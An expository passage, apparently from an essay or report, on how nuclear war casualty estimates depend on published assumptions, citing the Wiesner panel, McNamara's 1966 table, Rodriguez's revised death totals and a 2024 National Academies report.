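Anyone who dismisses these estimates as advocacy can check the published assumptions, replace the ones they doubt and recalculate the results. Jerome Wiesner's panel did this with the Pentagon's estimate in 1975, and the Princeton group did it again a decade later. Rodriguez first published a total of 35 million deaths in 2019. Readers found that her method had cut off the largest attacks, and she raised the total to 51 million later that year.

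Nobody could do the same for the first figures Schlesinger gave the Senate, because he never explained them, or for the blast-only totals of 1969, because they were secret. Daugherty and colleagues thought disclosing the assumptions was as important as producing an estimate.

Publishing an estimate's assumptions does not help if people ignore them, as many did with the 80 percent survival figure for crisis relocation. The National Academies committee noted that how analysts present a risk strongly affects how people understand and use it. A speaker could have used McNamara's 1966 table to claim 85 million lives saved or 10 million, depending on whether they expected the Soviet Union to respond.

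Checking an estimate's assumptions can show that it depends on Russia aiming at cities, or on two-thirds of evacuees finding shelter, but not whether either would happen. Governments may have better evidence about an adversary's plans, but they keep much of it secret. The 2023 committee's second task was to examine how such assumptions affect American security strategy. Its public report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), is a shortened version of a restricted one.
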